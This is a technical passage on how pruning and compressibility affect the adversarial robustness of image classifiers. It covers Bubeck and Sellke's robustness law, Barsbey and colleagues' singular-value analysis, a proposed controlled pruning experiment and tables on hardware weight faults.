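| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM, budget 0.1 | Average ℓ2 distance found by DeepFool |
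|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The sparse LeNet-300-100 is more robust than the dense version under FGSM but less robust under DeepFool, so whether sparsity helps or hurts depends on the attack. None of the networks had adversarial training. This is one of the early studies without PGD results, so the gains from moderate sparsity may disappear under a stronger attack.

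### A law that favours large networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that points the other way. Suppose a function f with p adjustable weights fits n training examples, each with d input values. If its average squared error on them is at most σ² − γ, where σ² is the noise in the labels and γ is positive, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

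where C is a constant and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. A function that fits the data this closely with only about n weights must be very steep somewhere. Keeping it smooth takes about nd weights.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function fits n random labels. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property called isoperimetry. Such a function is unlikely to match random labels, and the probability that it fits all n of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with p weights can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, so the probability that at least one of them fits is at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

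The law also applies to pruning and distillation. For networks with at most s nonzero weights, s replaces the parameter count p, apart from a logarithmic factor. Keeping 1% of the weights therefore raises the lower limit on steepness by up to a factor of ten. The limit also holds for distilled networks, because the teacher's size enters only through a logarithm.

This law rests on assumptions that the classifiers in the plots may not meet. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry or from a mixture of such distributions, the labels must contain noise, and the weights can't be extremely large. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to more distributions and to functions with several outputs, such as a classifier's scores for ten labels.

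The law also applies only to functions whose error on the training labels is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping might avoid its conclusion, citing the work on robust overfitting as evidence. The Lipschitz constant is also a function's steepest slope anywhere, measured in ℓ2, while a network's robust accuracy depends on its behavior within a small ℓ∞ distance of real images.

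They compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in what they call a highly speculative discussion. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but the pixels are far from independent. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law implies that a robust model needs roughly 1 to 10 million weights, which is at least the right order of magnitude.

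A newer result shows why that jump isn't a reliable measure of capacity. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* describes an MNIST network whose layers contain at most about 557,000 weights. After pruning 80% of them, which leaves at most 111,000, the network had 89.6% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues used. About half of the 200,000 weights at the jump were therefore enough for nearly the same robust accuracy. The jump is probably partly due to the difficulty of training small networks from scratch.

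### A few sensitive directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied what makes a network easy to compress. A layer suits low-rank factorization if a few of its singular values are much larger than the others. These values measure how much the layer stretches its input in different directions. A layer suits filter pruning if a few filters hold most of the total weight.

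Concentrating a layer's weight in fewer singular values can make the layer more sensitive. Suppose one layer has 100 singular values of 1, and another has one of 10 and 99 of zero. Both have the same overall size, because the squares of their singular values sum to 100. But the first layer stretches a change in its input by a factor of at most 1, while the second can stretch it by a factor of 10, which gives an attacker one very effective direction in which to perturb the input.

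For a layer with h inputs and outputs, they proved that

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F.$$

The left side is the largest stretch. On the right, $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of W's entries, and k is the number of dominant singular values. The other singular values make up a share τ of the total, and β measures how unequal the dominant ones are and is 0 when they are all equal. If k falls while the other terms stay the same, the limit on the stretch rises.

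In the example, h = 100 and $\|W\|_F$ = 10. The formula gives exactly 1 for the even layer but 100 for the concentrated one, whose real stretch is 10. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, a layer with a high value is not necessarily sensitive.

To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiplied the limits for all the layers and corrected for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. For a two-class problem with logistic loss, this gives

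$$\text{loss under attack} \;\le\; \text{ordinary loss} + \varepsilon\,\hat L\,\|C\|_2,$$

where ε is the ℓ2 budget, $\hat L$ is the combined limit and C contains the weights of the final layer. In a network with two hidden layers and varying rank, the bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured increase in loss.

Their clearest experiment used a small MNIST network. They added a penalty that pushed its first layer towards low rank, while keeping that layer's overall size fixed. As the penalty grew, the network became easier to compress and its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the layer's dominant directions, as the explanation predicts.

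Another experiment separated the effect of concentrating the weights from the effect of enlarging them. Enlarging all the weights made a network easier to attack one picture at a time. Concentrating the weights in fewer rows also made it vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, single changes that fool the network on many different pictures. A network that stretches its inputs strongly in a few directions would have this weakness.

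The effect persisted in ResNets and vision transformers, and under adversarial training. But most of these experiments compared unpruned networks that had been made more or less compressible, so they measure how much robustness a network loses when it is prepared for compression.

The researchers also pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18s for CIFAR-10, one trained to be compressible. The ordinary network was more robust when few filters were removed, but its accuracy collapsed when many were. The compressible network then did much better, though it never matched the unpruned ordinary network. Training for compressibility may therefore help someone who needs a small network, even though it would make a large one less robust.

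This doesn't contradict the argument of Guo and colleagues, because the two papers hold different things fixed. Randomly removing weights makes a layer smaller overall, which tends to lower its Lipschitz constant, whereas concentrating a fixed total in fewer directions tends to raise it. Deleting 99 of 100 equal singular values leaves the largest value unchanged, and it rises only if training then enlarges the one that remains. The effect on robustness therefore depends on both how many weights remain and how they change.

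Some compression methods may limit the loss of robustness. Barsbey and colleagues preserved more robustness by choosing the number of filters separately for each layer and by penalising large differences among the dominant filters. They also found that two existing methods for robust filter pruning, including HARP, already limit how much each layer can stretch its input, although they weren't designed to. They doubt that any method can eliminate the loss entirely, and they suggest combining moderate pruning with quantization or distillation.

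### An experiment that would isolate compression

To find out what pruning itself does, researchers could train one dense network adversarially, save it, and make several copies. One copy would stay dense and the others would be pruned to different sparsities. All of them would then get the same number of extra epochs, with the same pictures in the same order and the same attack. The effect of pruning is the difference

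$$R_{\text{pruned, trained further}} - R_{\text{dense, trained further}},$$

where R is robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If the saved network scores 49%, the dense copy 46% after further training and the pruned copy 45%, pruning cost 1 point and the extra training cost 3. The usual plot would attribute all 4 points to pruning.

Some further details matter:

- **Tuning.** Every copy needs the same number of trials to find its best learning rate and weight decay, because a setting that suits the dense network may cripple a sparse one.
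- **Stopping.** Robust accuracy on a separate validation set should decide when to stop each copy.
- **Training pictures.** A network that is too small should also do badly on attacked training pictures. If it does well on those and badly on test pictures, overfitting is the likelier cause.
- **Restored weights.** The researchers could return the removed weights to a pruned copy, starting from zero, and train it further alongside a copy that stays pruned. If only the restored copy recovers, the missing weights were holding it back.
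- **Ordinary training.** The same experiment without attacks would show how far clean accuracy survives pruning when a network has nothing else to learn. The usual plots can't show this, since their clean accuracy comes from networks that also had to learn robustness.
- **Repetition.** The whole procedure should start from several independently trained dense networks, as HARP's weak dense network on SVHN makes clear.

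A clear loss in this experiment would show that the chosen pruning method reduces robustness for that network and dataset, but another small network could still be more robust.

### When weights fail in the hardware

The usual curves also assume that every remaining weight works. In some chips that store weights in physical devices, a defect or wear can fix a weight permanently at zero. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* simulated such faults in software by setting a random share of a network's remaining weights to zero. These are the accuracies of the adversarially trained MNIST network under PGD at a budget of 0.3, in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs:

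| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% faults | 80% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 60.5 ± 29.5 | 11.3 ± 0.2 |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 71.1 ± 10.6 | 11.9 ± 1.1 |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 81.1 ± 4.7 | 12.5 ± 2.0 |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3 | 79.0 ± 7.4 | 11.4 ± 0.1 |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3 | 54.8 ± 17.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |

Pruning had no clear effect on fault tolerance. At 40% faults, the network with 40% of its weights pruned scored 21 points higher than the dense one, but the standard error of that difference is about 13 points. With only five runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

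Adversarial training had a clearer effect. As faults increased, the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks began to fall sooner than that of ordinarily trained ones, with a noticeable gap beyond 20% faults. The most robust network on a standard plot might therefore lose more accuracy when hardware fails. The study covers one small network and one kind of fault, so the results may not hold for larger classifiers or real chips.

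The table also bears on the capacity argument, because a weight stuck at zero is the same as a weight pruned at random without retraining. The dense network with 80% faults and the fault-free network with 80% pruning have about the same number of working weights. The first scores 11.3%, close to what a network gets by giving every digit the same label, while the second scores 89.6%. The number of weights can't explain that 78-point gap, so it must come from which weights were removed and from the retraining after pruning.
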